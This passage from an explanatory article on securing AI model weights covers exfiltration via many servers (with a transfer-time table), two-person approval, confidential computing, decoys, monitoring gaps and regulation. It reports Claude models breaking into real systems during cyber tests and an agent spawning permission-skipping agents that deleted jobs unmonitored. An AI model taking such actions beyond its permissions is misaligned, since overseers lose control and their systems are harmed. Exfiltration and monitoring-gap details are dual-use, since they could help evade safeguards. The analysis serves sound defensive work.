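If each server has its own limit on outgoing data, a thief who controls 100 servers can send a different part of the model from each at the same time.

| Exits at 0.5 megabits per second each | 2-terabyte model | 0.5-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 days | 93 days |
| 10 | 37 days | 9 days |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 22 hours |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 2 hours |

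At a popular service, a limit on the combined traffic would have to be too loose to close this gap. The developer can instead set a strict limit on traffic to unfamiliar addresses and a looser one on answers to customers. A thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers, which is harder but not impossible.

The second column assumes that the thief shrinks the model before sending it. He would need to run his own program inside the developer's network to do this, which gives the developer another chance to catch him. Shrinking the model also makes it less accurate, but many thieves would accept that to finish in a quarter of the time.

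Limits on outgoing data do not cover an exit that nobody knows about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cyber tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Nobody took any model weights, but a supposedly closed environment was open to the internet, much as Capital One's firewall passed on requests that it should have refused.

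Anthropic's partners also hold copies of its models. In February 2026 Anthropic listed Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the services that offered its main models, and Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for versions built for national security work. A bandwidth limit on Anthropic's own network doesn't protect a copy on a partner's network. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security and gives nine examples, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs and approval for access. A bandwidth limit isn't among the examples, though the partners may have one.

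Finally, a network limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, and a 2-terabyte portable drive fits in a pocket. Guards, searches and encrypted disks defend against this, and in a rented data centre they are mostly the cloud provider's job.

### Approval by a second person

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then has to approve the request, and the access ends automatically after a limited time.

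Requiring both the key and a colleague's approval would have been a serious obstacle to someone who stole a researcher's password. The thief would have to persuade the colleague that the request was genuine, and the colleague might well phone to check if it came at three in the morning while the researcher was on holiday.

Requiring a second person to approve access would not have stopped Thompson's method, because she used a machine's role. An inference server has to load the weights whenever it restarts, and nobody can approve each restart by hand. A developer could require a second person to approve changes to what that role may do, which might have prevented the firewall's excess permissions at Capital One. Anthropic does something similar by requiring extra reviews for some changes to the code behind its security systems, and it uses Claude to help review the routine changes.

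Requiring a second person to approve exports could have stopped the theft at a Snowflake customer. A company could require approval for copying an entire table to a stage, though it couldn't have someone approve every query an analyst runs. The nightly backup would need an exemption, as it would from a quota.

Approval also works less well when there are many requests. An approver who gets 50 a day, rather than two a week, will probably approve most of them without reading the reasons. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests its staff make.

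### Approved software and protected memory

Anthropic's laptops use binary allowlisting, which means they run only software on an approved list. An infostealer hidden in a pirated game wouldn't be on the list, so the laptop wouldn't run it. Anthropic claims only that this control, together with its malware detection, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Most infostealers of the kind used in 2024 fit that description.

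The list doesn't cover contractors' own laptops, where many of the 2024 infections occurred. Anthropic also mentions device authorisation, which lets only known devices connect. The two controls work best together, because a contractor's password is then useless on any machine the company doesn't manage. Neither would have affected Thompson, who ran her commands on her own computer and never logged in as an employee.

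Hardware-protected memory, also called confidential computing, deals with her last step, copying the data. In a typical design, the weights stay encrypted in storage, and the storage service doesn't have the key. When a server needs the weights, its processor produces a signed statement of which software the server is running. A separate key service checks the statement and releases the key only if the software is on its approved list. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory that even the server's administrator can't read.

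With this design, a thief who had a role like the one Thompson used could still copy the files, but only in encrypted form. The design would have helped Snowflake's customers much less, because analysts have to see the answers to their queries, and anyone with an analyst's password can see them too.

In 2024, RAND recommended confidential computing for model weights. The ten controls in the August 2026 summary do not include it, though the risk report may not list everything the company does. Even with confidential computing, a flaw in the approved software could let an attacker read the weights from inside the protected area.

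### Does anyone answer the alerts?

Anthropic says it monitors access to its weights and raises automatic alerts on suspicious activity. It also uses decoys, and its October 2024 plans included fake model weights. A decoy produces very few false alarms, because no one has a legitimate reason to open it. If Capital One had put a decoy among its 700 buckets, Thompson's copy command might have triggered an alert as soon as it reached the decoy.

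Decoys work only if somebody responds to the alerts they trigger. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks in May 2025, just above its own minimum of 5%. It didn't publish how quickly those employees respond to an alert.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and got a key that let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos had been reachable for about two weeks by then. Capital One was also slow to detect its breach and quick to respond once it knew. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, so no weights were at risk.

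In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents, and the company noticed only when one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm it, because there is no record to check. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

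A thief who copies weights deletes nothing, so he wouldn't give himself away that way. The incident suggests that Anthropic's monitoring has gaps that would help a quiet thief go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the separate alerts on weight access failed.

Controls can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled them also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. These filters don't protect model weights, but the case is a reason not to assume that every listed control works.

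### Which attackers are out of scope?

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly rather than pursue a particular target. That range would have included both Thompson and the Snowflake group. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

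It also excludes what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders. The company uses the term for anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, whatever their skills. A researcher who can ask a colleague to approve temporary access is therefore out of scope. The approval process still makes theft harder for her, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would be enough to stop her.

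Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the broader exclusion that replaced this a minor revision. It seems more significant because, in the same month that the company put the standard into effect, the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model.

Readers can compare such claims using RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, SL4 should stop most operations by state agencies, and SL5 should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible without further research and help from national security agencies. Anthropic's description of ASL-3 is closest to SL3, though RAND expects SL3 to stop some insiders whom Anthropic excludes.

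In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic made this change in February 2026 without lowering any of its existing protections.

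Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing development than to security, because a stolen model can do harm whatever other companies do. Strong security at one developer achieves less if a thief can take an equally good model from another, but that doesn't apply to a developer whose model is well ahead of the rest.

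The original reason for excluding states was that the models would add little to their ability to do harm. That was plausible in 2025, when the main concern was people with a basic science degree making weapons that a state could already make. It is less convincing for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic has limited to invited users because of its hacking abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*) objects that Anthropic still takes only ASL-3 precautions, and writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole an even more capable model that the company uses internally.

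Anthropic said in its August report that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it blocks other ways of copying its models, such as training another model on their answers.

Anthropic's plans don't close the gap soon. In 2025 the company wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. A year later, in its public list of safety goals, it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. It also wrote there that AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. That capability is one of the points at which the company recommends SL4. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of other security improvements by July 2027.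 These goals are not binding.

### What does the law require, and who checks?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. Those who sign it have to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders.

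Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or require an outside security audit. Developers have to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

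In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to go further and require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Developers would also have to run regular break-in tests on their defences and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found. These rules would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. Anthropic also wants governments to try running some of the tests themselves.

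For now, developers arrange and pay for most of the outside checks on their security. Anthropic has several security certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, for which independent auditors assess whether a company manages its security properly and follows its own controls. These audits aren't designed to establish whether a skilled thief could copy a model. Anthropic also hires outside testers to attack its systems. It says an early audit of its ASL-3 design led to important suggestions, but it hasn't described them.

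*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a more open check. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar test of the controls on model weights, with published results, would be much better evidence than a list of ten controls with six redacted caveats.
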